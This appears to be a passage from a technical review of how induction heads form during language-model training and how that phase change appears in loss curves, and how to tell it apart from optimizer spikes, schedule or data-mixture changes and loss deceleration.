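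In ordinary text, the same circuit causes only a slight bend in the loss curve, because copying affects few predictions. If the loss on 5% of predictions fell by 2.08 nats, the size of Reddy's cliff, the average loss would fall by 0.10 nats. This drop is also harder to see against a loss that is already falling steadily, whereas in the synthetic tasks the loss stays flat before the drop because there is little else to learn.

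Data can also prevent the circuit from forming by making it unnecessary. In a version of Reddy's task with a fixed set of item classes, the network could memorize each class's label instead of reading it from the context. When only some sequences contained a matching item, the network always ended up memorizing, because memorization worked for every sequence. When some sequences used new classes, it learned both methods. Ordinary text is more like this last case, since new names and variables keep appearing.

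### Repetition and the length of the plateau

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why repetition speeds up learning. Suppose the right answer depends on one of the T tokens in the context. Attention starts out roughly uniform, so that token gets only about 1/T of the attention and has little effect on the output or the weight updates. If the token appears B times, its copies together get about B/T of the attention, and learning starts faster.

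In their simplest model, the length of the plateau is proportional to T√d/B, where d is the dimension of the inputs. In small transformers trained on a similar task, it followed

plateau length ≈ 0.76 d^1.29 (T/B)^0.80

Doubling the number of repeats shortened the plateau by about 43%. Another experiment used a task that requires an induction head, in which the model sees a list of pairs and must complete one of them. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability to do this take nearly five times as long to appear. Repeating the relevant pair within the context made it appear up to four times sooner. Making a few tokens more common across the whole training set, without repeating them within a context, made it appear up to twice as soon.

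Too much repetition in the training data led to a shortcut. If the relevant pair appears several times, the model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value in the context, without matching anything. The shortcut fails on sequences without repetition, so a model that does well in training can still do poorly on the test.

Aoyama and colleagues cut web text into short chunks and varied the share of chunks that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. When more chunks had repeats, the best prefix-matching score rose more steeply (rank correlation 0.93) and ended higher. When only 30% of chunks had repeats, induction heads did not form within the billion tokens of training.

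The share of chunks with repeats was not significantly correlated with when the rise began (correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but the p-value implies only seven models, too few to rule out an effect. More repetition may well start the rise somewhat earlier, and a larger experiment could detect this.

The results also conflict less with those of Zucchet and colleagues than they appear to. Aoyama and colleagues measured when prefix matching starts to rise, while Zucchet and colleagues measured how long the model took to reach 5% accuracy on the pair-completion task. A steeper rise reaches a fixed threshold sooner even if it starts at the same time.

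More repetition should make the bump in the loss curve larger and possibly quicker. If twice as many tokens benefited and the drop took half as long, the bend would be eight times as sharp by the earlier rule. But the experiment doesn't establish that the drop gets quicker, because a score that climbs twice as high in the same time also has twice the slope.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

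Counting repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues separate two properties of a text:

- **Frequency**, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context.
- **Reliability**, P_B, is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of those three repeats, the third "the", is followed by a word that also followed it earlier ("cat"), so the reliability is also 0.33.

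The team trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. They generated the training sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text and adjusted the second half of each 64-token sequence to have the chosen values. They then fitted a formula to the best prefix-matching score in each model. The fitted score is above one half where

P_B > 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

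At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary is a reliability of 0.37. A reliability of 0.5 is above it, and the fitted score is about 0.83. With the values swapped, to a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, the boundary is 0.20, so the point is below it and the fitted score is about 0.02.

In both settings, 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair, but the settings differ in how often copying would be wrong. In the first, a repeated token appears 10% of the time, and copying what followed it earlier is right in half of those cases. In the second, a repeated token appears 50% of the time, and copying is right in only a tenth of those cases, so a circuit that copied every time would probably raise the average loss.

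The boundary is useful for comparing settings but doesn't apply directly to ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues guess that the thresholds in web text are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15, based on the context lengths at which heads formed there. At those frequencies, however, their formula requires a reliability of about 0.29 to 0.37. One possible reason for the gap is that the generated data spread repetition evenly over all tokens. In real text, names and technical terms may repeat much more reliably than other words, so a head can learn to copy them even if the average reliability is low.

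Properties of the data other than frequency and reliability also matter. In an experiment with nine artificial languages, induction heads didn't form in any language where each token was independent of the one before, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. This result depends on the measure, as others showed some copying in such languages. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, just below the boundary, heads formed in only one language. Its tokens fell into categories, and a few tokens were very common while most were rare, as in natural language.

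### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the reward for copying without changing the text. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. HAPAX leaves a token's loss out of the average that training minimizes whenever the token completes a pair that has already occurred in the context, but the token stays in the model's input.

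The team trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

HAPAX ignored 31.7% of the tokens, so the model might have copied poorly just because it had less to learn from. A third model, trained as a control, ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the random-mask model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because its training didn't reward copying.

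The in-context learning score jumped in the normal model but not in the HAPAX model. The normal model's jump also disappeared when the team computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict. This is good evidence that the jump during the phase change comes mainly from copying.

Other forms of learning from context developed without the jump. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% correct and the normal model 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the answer, the HAPAX model did better, scoring 22.1% against the normal model's 15.1%. The main comparison uses one run per condition, though two further runs with different seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

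The experiment doesn't measure how much copying contributes to the bump. After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the random-mask model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. The gap of about 1.1 nats is far larger than the earlier estimate of 0.05 to 0.16 nats, mostly because the HAPAX model, besides lacking induction heads, learns to *avoid* completing repeated pairs. Such a completion is never the right answer among the tokens that count towards its training loss, but avoiding them hurts the model on the full validation text. Of the HAPAX model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the score of the right token, compared with two in the normal model.

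The 31.7% also isn't comparable with the 6.4% of tokens that Arora and colleagues counted, because they left out pairs that are common in the training data, while HAPAX includes pairs like "of the", which a model can often predict without using an earlier occurrence.

Şahin and colleagues also cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who were able to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters by giving some tokens more or less weight during training.

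### Which texts help the heads form

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training examples most helpful to induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, program code, database records and even meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The study used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and estimated how much each example's weight update changed a particular head's score. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence.

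The team then tested these estimates by changing the training data. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Adding copies of them made the heads form sooner, while leaving out or adding random examples had little effect. But the scores ended up at similar levels in every case, so these examples mostly affect how fast the heads form rather than whether they form.

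This fits the earlier result that the heads still develop when training skips 95% of the examples in a 100-step window. The examples were skipped at random, which is like using a batch one twentieth the size. By the batch-size law of Aoyama and colleagues, that should roughly triple the number of steps the heads need to form, but not prevent them from forming. The experiment therefore suggests that useful examples are plentiful, but it doesn't show that the amount of data is irrelevant.

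*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that tokens in repeated patterns influence one another most at the phase change. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that influential examples are spread evenly over training, but the two results are compatible if the supply of useful text stays constant while the model's sensitivity to it changes. A half-formed circuit can improve a lot from an example that would have had little effect earlier.

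Adding repetition to the training data doesn't necessarily make induction heads more important to the model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short strings of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into a deduplicated version of the Pile. In models with 130 million to a billion parameters, this increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve performance on few-shot tasks. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text. The added strings seem to have produced more copying heads with overlapping functions. So a steeper rise in prefix matching may not come with a proportionally larger drop in the loss on ordinary text.

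### Mixtures of prose, code and web text

A language model's training data come from several domains, and each contributes to the aggregate loss in proportion to its share of the tokens. Suppose code makes up 10% of the tokens, as it did in the 2022 study, and the losses on all domains drop at the same time during the phase change. If the loss drops by 0.30 nats on code and 0.08 nats on everything else (invented figures), the aggregate loss drops by 0.03 + 0.072, or about 0.10 nats. In the earlier example, a drop spread over one doubling of training had to exceed 0.27 nats to break convexity on a linear axis. With the same background slope, the code curve would have a bump, but the aggregate curve wouldn't.

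Some evidence suggests that code benefits more. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) notes that repeated patterns are frequent in code. The study measured how much small changes to different heads affected the loss of a small language model. On code, changes to the induction heads affected the loss considerably more than changes to heads that handle common phrases. One of the model's two induction heads seemed to specialize in patterns typical of code. But the study measured how important the heads are, not how far the loss fell when they formed.

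The effect of deduplicating web text is harder to predict. Deduplication mainly removes repeated documents, but induction heads depend on repetition within one context. An article that mentions the same person ten times is just as repetitive after its duplicates are removed. Stricter filters that remove boilerplate, long tables or garbled strings could matter more, because these resemble the examples that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found most influential. Judging by that paper's deletion experiments, such filtering would probably slow the heads' formation and soften the bump without preventing either.

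The loss could also drop at different times in different domains, which would blur the aggregate curve. If the drop came after twice as much training for half the mixture as for the other half, the sharpest bend on a logarithmic axis would be about half as sharp. The total drop would then have to be about 0.09 nats instead of 0.05 to break convexity.

Within one model, the transition seems unlikely to appear much later in one domain than in another, because the same heads serve all of them. Once a head can copy a variable name, it can usually copy a surname too. Some delay is possible if the heads first respond to exact repeats in code and only later to the looser repetition in prose. Separate models trained on each domain could differ more, since each would form its heads from its own data. However, the books-only models in the 2022 study behaved much like the others.

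Besides averaging the loss curves, mixing data can change when a model learns something. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), transformers trained on several synthetic in-context tasks together left the loss plateau sooner than those trained on one task alone. Adding one of the tasks shortened the plateaus of the others but not its own. The proposed explanation is that the tasks share a structure that is slow to learn, so training on each one helps the model learn the rest. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), there is still no clear theory of when diversity helps. If language works the same way, a little code in the mixture could make the phase change happen earlier for prose too. This is plausible because repetitive examples make induction heads form sooner in Pythia.

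No published loss curves for separate domains seem to follow a language model closely through the phase change, so the idea that the loss curve bends more for code than for prose is still a prediction. It would be fairly easy to test, because the Pile labels each document with its source. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their normally trained model every 100 steps, or about every 210 million tokens, which gives about 19 checkpoints between 1 and 5 billion tokens. Running these on fixed samples of code, books and web text would give a separate curve for each. Splitting each sample into tokens that complete a repeated pair and tokens that don't would also show whether a larger drop in loss on code comes from copying or from something else the model learns at the same time.

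## Telling a forming mechanism from an instability or a schedule change

Even a loss log with a point for every step contains features that a reader could mistake for a forming mechanism. Some come from unstable optimization, some from a change in settings or data, and one from a general slowdown in learning early in training.

### Upward spikes

Loss spikes are usually easy to tell from the induction bump because the loss rises and then recovers, whereas in the bump it need only fall faster than before. Most spikes are also very short. In the first phase of training the 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. But in one long spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 nats and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, which is twice the length of the phase change in the 2022 models.

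One cause of spikes lies in Adam, the optimizer behind most language model training. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient, and divides the weight's update by the square root of v:

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

update = −η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of g, v is a running average of g², η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. The effective step size is roughly η/√v, so it grows when gradients have been small for a while. If the step grows too large for the curvature of the loss surface, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

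This can happen even if the loss surface never changes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the simple loss ½θ². In theory, the limit for η/√v on this loss is 38 with the usual momentum setting. At every learning rate tested, the ratio reached about 38 just before the loss spiked.

The spike becomes large because v reacts too slowly. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the updates became unstable at iteration 782 and the gradients started to grow, but v kept shrinking until iteration 845. The loss recovered only after v had risen enough to make the steps smaller. With less momentum and a much shorter memory for v (β₂ = 0.5), v kept pace with the gradients and the loss only oscillated.

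The team found the same pattern in a transformer with 10 million parameters. Before each of its seven spikes, v shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step in some of the weights, almost exactly β₂, which was 0.999. In a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. These results are good evidence that the lag contributes to spikes in real language models. However, the proof covers only the one-dimensional case, and the team expects the shape of the loss surface to matter too.

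A low β₂ doesn't prevent all spikes. The K2-Horizon models used 0.95, so v averaged over roughly the last 20 steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model still had 403 spikes in its final training history. Bad data can also cause spikes, as in the Mellum2 run.

The fast fall after a spike can look like a transition, especially if smoothing has flattened the spike. Comparing the loss after the recovery with the trend from before the spike helps tell the two apart. If the loss returns to the old trend, the fall was only a recovery. If it settles below that trend, the case is less clear, because Bai and colleagues suggest that some spikes mark a move to a different region of the loss surface, so a spike and a lasting change in the model could occur together.

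Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is another test, but the checkpoint must be early enough. The loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase. An automatic loss monitor restarted the run repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. After a restart from step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. The later checkpoint probably already contained the conditions for the instability. A forming mechanism should reappear even after a restart from the earlier checkpoint, because the data and the training objective still favour it.

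### Why a spike detector misses the bump

The K2-Horizon team counted spikes with a detector from the report on the earlier K2-V2 model. It compares the loss yₜ with its rolling median mₜ over the most recent 1% of the full training length:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 MADₜ)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its rolling median in the same window. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Because z uses medians, a few extreme losses barely affect the baseline.

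The detector flags only losses far above the baseline. If a loss curve has no noise and never rises, the current loss is always the lowest in its window, so it is never above the median and z is never positive. A brief slowing brings z closer to zero, and a faster fall makes it more negative. In the largest K2-Horizon model, where the noise is typically 0.012 nats, the loss would have to be about 0.06 nats above its recent median to trigger the detector.

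Flagging very negative values of z instead wouldn't solve the problem. The median lags behind a falling curve, so z is negative throughout the steep early part of training, whether or not a transition occurs.

The window is also far too long. For the four K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens, 1% of training is 11,000 steps, or about 219 billion tokens, which is nearly 90 times the length of the 2022 phase change. If induction heads form within roughly the first 20 billion tokens, a window that ends there reaches back to the first step and includes the whole initial fall from about 12 nats. The typical deviation in that window would mostly reflect this fall, so even a small upward bump might go undetected. A log with no flagged spikes is therefore not evidence that the loss curve had no transitions.

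### Changes in settings and data

A change in a training setting can bend the loss curve at the step where it takes effect. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay in their small models at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so reducing it changes the balance between shrinking and learning. The change produced a slight kink at exactly the same step in all the small models, including the one-layer models, which have no induction bump.

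Lowering the learning rate can have a much larger effect. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained the same models both with a constant learning rate after warm-up and with a gradual decay. Their 472-million-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.80 nats at the constant rate and 2.69 with the decay. This 0.11-nat difference is within the range estimated earlier for literal copying. A gradual decay spreads the gain over much of the run, but many recent runs hold the learning rate constant and lower it only near the end, which concentrates the gain in a short stretch.

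A change in the data mixture can make the loss change abruptly even if the model stays the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that the loss is 3.0 nats on prose and 1.5 on code, and the mixture switches from 50% code to 60%. The average loss falls from 2.25 to 2.10 nats within a single step. If the share of code decreases instead, the loss jumps upwards.

Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, trained two versions of LilMoo, a Hindi language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. One was trained only on Hindi text, in a single stage, and its loss fell steadily. The other was trained on Hindi and English in three stages with different mixtures, and its loss curve has abrupt jumps, which the team attributes to the changes in data. The two runs also used different learning-rate schedules, but the learning rate was constant at both stage changes in the three-stage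 run, so it can't explain the jumps.

The share of Hindi in the three-stage run rose only slightly, from 48.5% to 52% and then 53%, so a reader who knew just the language shares might not expect a jump. The jumps probably came mostly from changes within each language, as the later stages drew more on higher-quality text.

Several changes coincided when the largest K2-Horizon model entered its second training phase. The team changed the data, discarded the optimizer's running averages and restarted the learning rate near zero. The loss averaged 0.88 nats over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The learning rate took 1,000 steps to reach its full value, so those first 100 steps together moved the weights about as much as five steps at the full rate. The new data must therefore account for most of the jump. The loss was still 0.98 nats at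 the end of the second phase, which also suggests that the new data was harder to predict.

### An early slowdown at a similar token count

Another feature is easy to confuse with the induction bump because of its timing. Mircea and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them. They call the bend *loss deceleration* and describe the loss after it as

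L(T) ≈ L_d (t_d/T)^(r_d)

where t_d is the step at which the two lines meet, L_d is the loss there and r_d is the slope of the second line. The team trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and added the loss curves of two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The bend came between steps 3,700 and 6,000 in all eight.

The team's own runs used about half a million tokens per step, so their bends came at 2.4 to 3.1 billion tokens, close to the start of the 2022 window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The OLMo models used about 4 million tokens per step, and their bends came at roughly 15 to 18 billion tokens.

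The match with the 2022 window is mostly a coincidence of batch size. When Mircea and colleagues trained their 144-million-parameter model with 4 million tokens per step, the bend moved from about step 6,000 to step 4,900, but from 3.1 billion tokens to about 20 billion.

Loss deceleration is also a slowdown in how fast the loss falls, while the induction bump starts with a speed-up. The two could still be related, because the loss must fall more slowly again once the induction heads have formed, and a fit with only one bend might place its bend at that point.

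The timing doesn't rule this out. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads began to form after about 810 steps, with half a million tokens per step. Mircea and colleagues used a 2,000-step warm-up, and the rough correction for warm-up moves the start of formation to about step 1,800 in their runs. If the phase change then lasted until the step count had tripled, as in the small 2022 models, it would end near step 5,400.

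The size of the slowdown is a better argument against a common cause. In the fitted lines for the 472-million-parameter model, loss falls by about 0.55 nats over the last doubling of training before the bend and by about 0.08 nats over the first doubling after it. Even if all of the estimated 0.16 nats from copying came just before the bend, copying would explain only about a third of the difference. The end of the phase change may contribute to the bend, but it can't be the main cause.

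Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to *zero-sum learning*, in which an update that improves some tokens makes others worse. They measure how much the changes in per-token loss Δℓᵢ cancel out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 if all tokens improve and 1 if gains and losses cancel completely. The change in average loss equals M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the per-token changes. During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the average improvement shrank from 0.375 to 0.025 nats. The smaller changes account for a factor of 1.5 and the increased cancellation for a factor of 10.

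This calculation describes the slowdown but doesn't fully explain it. D must be close to 1 whenever the average loss barely changes while individual losses still move a lot, whatever the cause. The team therefore also measured the gradients, and found that those of different tokens increasingly pointed in opposite directions as the slowdown approached. This makes their explanation more plausible but doesn't show why the gradients became opposed at that point.

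The training schedule may also affect when the bend appears. All of the team's main runs had a 2,000-step warm-up, so a bend whose timing depends on the number of steps and hardly on the number of tokens could partly be an effect of the warm-up. The larger OLMo model had a 5,000-step warm-up and a later bend than the smaller one, which the team also thinks is likely due to the warm-up. Their test of learning-rate decay doesn't settle this, because it changed only what happened after the warm-up.

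The slowdown can also be gradual. In the fitted curves, 80% of the change in slope happens while the number of steps grows by a factor of 2.4 in the smallest model, but by about 28 in the two OLMo models. The fits also assume that the loss could eventually reach zero. If it approaches a floor above zero, an ordinary power law would flatten on these axes without any special event.

### A sudden drop when BERT learns syntax

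In one well-studied case, a visible drop in the loss does accompany a forming mechanism. The model is BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained a standard 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, after the warm-up had ended at step 10,000.

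The team also measured how closely the attention heads' strongest connections match the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its object. They tested grammar by checking how often the model scores the grammatical sentence higher in a pair of nearly identical ones. The attention measure jumped at the start of the drop in loss and then levelled off. As the loss kept falling, the model became much better at grammar.

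To locate such changes, Chen and colleagues look for the point where the slope of a measure f changes most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The expression's largest value marks the start of a sudden improvement in a rising measure, and its most negative value marks the start of a sudden drop in the loss. The expression is never negative on a convex curve, so it is a better way to search for an induction bump than a spike detector if Δ is shorter than the bump and the noise is small.

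The order of events alone doesn't prove that syntactic attention caused the improvement, so the team added a term to the training loss that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. With the penalty, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later improvement in grammar clearly appeared, and the model ended up with a higher loss. With the reward, the loss fell earlier but was worse later in training.

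This is strong evidence that the model needs such attention to learn grammar in the usual way. It is less clear that grammar itself is what matters, because the penalty also keeps the model from using the linked words for other purposes.

The penalized model had a different break in its loss curve, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute it to another strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. Blocking one mechanism can therefore reveal a transition that the original curve did not show, and an unexpected bend in such an experiment doesn't mean that the blocked mechanism formed anyway.

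The drop lasted from about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, again within the 2022 window. BERT has a different objective and a much smaller batch, so this is further evidence that a matching token count is a poor guide to the cause of a bend.

### Checks that separate the cases

The table shows how each feature should respond to three checks. Some entries are expectations, since nobody has run every check on every feature.

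| Feature | New seed and data order | Fixed held-out text | What should move or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | Different step, or no spike | Visible in checkpoints saved during the spike | Lower β₂, or a restart from well before it |
| Change in weight decay or learning rate | Same step | Visible | Changing the setting at another step |
| Switch of data mixture | Same step | Jump mostly disappears | Switching the data at another step |
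| Loss deceleration | Similar step | Visible | A different optimizer |
| Forming mechanism | Similar step | Visible if enough tokens improve | A change that helps or blocks the mechanism |

In a test by Mircea and colleagues, the bend in the loss curve came at step 1,569 with the Muon optimizer and at step 5,650 with a version of Adam.

Repeating the run with new seeds mainly rules out accidents. It can't distinguish a forming mechanism from a scheduled change, because a scheduled change also recurs at the same step in every run. The data order should change along with the initial weights, since otherwise an unusual batch could affect every run at the same point.

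Comparing runs with different schedules is more informative, but changing the learning rate before the bend can also change when a mechanism forms. A cleaner test is to start two runs from the same checkpoint shortly before a scheduled change and make the change in only one. If the bend appears in both, the change did not cause it.

Measuring loss on fixed held-out text removes both batch noise and the jumps caused by new data mixtures. The passages also need to stay the same length. Mircea and colleagues found that training on sequences of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024 seemed to lower the loss after the slowdown, but the advantage disappeared when they tested all the models on passages of 1,024 tokens. The longer training sequences had contained more late tokens, which are easier to predict.

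Checking which tokens' loss changed can identify the mechanism more directly. A spike or a new learning rate probably affects many unrelated tokens, while induction heads mostly affect repeated text. Researchers can recompute the average loss without the tokens whose preceding token appeared earlier in the passage. If the bend in the curve disappears, copying is the likely cause, and head scores from the same checkpoints can confirm it.

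## Measurements that show the transition when the average loss does not

If researchers know which mechanism should be forming, they can measure the loss on text where that mechanism matters most. Other methods search for transitions without a specific target, but they usually need more checkpoints or computation, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Targeted measurements

Copying helps predict only a few percent of the tokens in ordinary text, but when a string of random tokens is followed by an exact copy, it helps predict nearly every token in the second half. If the tokens come uniformly from a vocabulary of 65,536, no model can have an average loss below 11.1 nats on the first half. A model that gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 nats on the second half. The loss there can therefore fall by about 11 nats, roughly a hundred times the estimated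 drop in the average loss.

A training program could also run the test at every step, adding about 0.1% to the computation used for training. A hundred such sequences of 512 tokens are about 0.3% of a batch of 16.8 million tokens, and running a model without updating it takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text. Testing during training would avoid the need for early checkpoints, which few runs have.

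Loss by token position can be measured on ordinary text. Besides the in-context learning score, which compares only two positions, Olsson and colleagues plotted how quickly the loss falls with the logarithm of the position, at every position and throughout training. This plot shows where in a text the model improves. But anything that helps a model use distant text can lower the loss at late positions, so head scores are still needed to link the change to induction heads.

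Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with simple word statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measures how well a model's probabilities match how often each word occurs overall and how often it follows the preceding four words. The weight of overall frequency rises sharply from near zero and later falls, while the weight of the five-word statistics jumps.

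These changes are not a sign of induction heads, because they also occur in RWKV and Mamba models, which have no attention heads. Their timing also differs from that of induction heads. Models trained with about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models trained with 2 million, whereas induction heads usually take more steps to form when batches are smaller.

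### Principal components of per-token losses

Researchers can use principal component analysis to detect a transition without knowing what is forming in the model. Olsson and colleagues measured each model's losses on the same 10,000 tokens throughout training and plotted its path along the two main directions of variation in those losses. The paths of the multi-layer models turned at the phase change.

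The model's path through the 10,000-dimensional space of token losses can turn clearly even if the average loss curve barely bends. If the loss on one token falls by 2 nats and the loss on another rises by 2 nats, the average stays the same but the model's position in that space changes.

A turn in the path is weak evidence on its own, because the principal components of a random walk also trace smooth curves with turns. Hoogland and colleagues discuss this problem for the vectors that encode token positions in their model. They would expect the first component to explain about 61% of the variance in a random walk, but it explained 94%, so they concluded that the vectors lay roughly along a line. The 2022 study's best safeguard against this problem is its one-layer model, whose path did not turn in the same analysis.

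The first two components also mostly reflect changes that affect many tokens. A skill that helps with one token in 10,000 would change about one of the 10,000 losses, so it would almost certainly not show in these components. Wang and colleagues fit a separate sigmoid to each token's loss, but each fit allows only one main drop.

### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

A token's loss may fall several times as the model learns different skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate these drops with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which assumes that learning different skills moves the weights in different directions.

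1. **Choose directions.** At regular points in training, POLCA finds the direction in which the loss surface curves most, leaving out directions it has already chosen. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
2. **Divide up the loss.** Between two checkpoints, movement along direction b changes the loss on token x by about

   ΔL_b(x) ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨b, Δθ⟩

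The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. If the slope is −5 nats per unit and the weights move 0.02 units (invented figures), the loss falls by 0.1 nats. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature. Summing the changes over training gives each token a *projected loss* curve for each direction.
3. **Group the tokens.** POLCA discards directions in which the average projected loss rises, since these probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, it discards tokens whose projected loss rises and groups the others by the shape of their curves.

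The team first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, so the team knew in advance which tokens depended on this skill. Clusters based on ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by their place in the answer, but not by whether they needed a carry. At most 51.4% of the tokens in any cluster needed one, which is close to chance, since with random digits a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5%.

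In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the tokens needed a carry. This cluster contained about 74% of all tokens that needed a carry, excluding those the clustering algorithm marked as outliers. An older method that divides the loss among individual weights reached 79.2%.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted *hidden breakthroughs*, defined as breakthroughs that start on average after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss curves.

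In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, some POLCA clusters corresponded to grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When the loss was projected onto one direction, it moved in opposite ways for noun phrases that rename another noun and for similar phrases in lists. In several clusters, the projected loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss changed smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mainly revealed one simple skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens.

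The experiment doesn't show whether POLCA can detect induction heads. The English model trained on about 115 million tokens, and the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which ignores the learning rate, predicts that the heads would start to form after about 50 million. But the team labelled clusters by the parts of speech of each token and the three before it. These labels could not identify a cluster of tokens that complete a repeated pair, so POLCA may have found such a cluster without the team recognizing it.

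### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom a model's weights have to change without raising the loss. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε. This range shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, λ is ¼, and a weight that has no effect contributes nothing. The coefficient is therefore a little like a count of the weights in use, and a higher value means a more complex model. Steepness doesn't matter, since 100w² has the same coefficient as w².

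Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by starting a random walk at each checkpoint. The walk favours weights with low loss and stays near its starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a fixed scale factor. The more freedom the weights have, the less the loss rises during the walk. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, which a model in training has not reached. The team found the estimates stable if the walk stayed close enough to the checkpoint, but has no full explanation for why this works.

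They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated complexity briefly levelled off. In their small language model, this split the formation of the induction circuit into two stages. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the previous-token heads strengthened and the estimated complexity fell. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the prefix-matching scores rose and in-context learning improved. The boundary between these stages is not clearly visible in the loss curve.

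The fall in complexity is surprising because a new mechanism was forming. In the transitions that Hoogland and colleagues' theory describes best, a model becomes more complex in exchange for a lower loss. They suggest that the fall in complexity may be related to how the heads interact, but they did not establish the cause.

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds, but their boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and how flat the curve must be to count as level. The team found no important change in the model during the fifth stage, which split into further stages in three of the runs. A boundary can therefore suggest when in training to look for a change, but it doesn't identify what changed.

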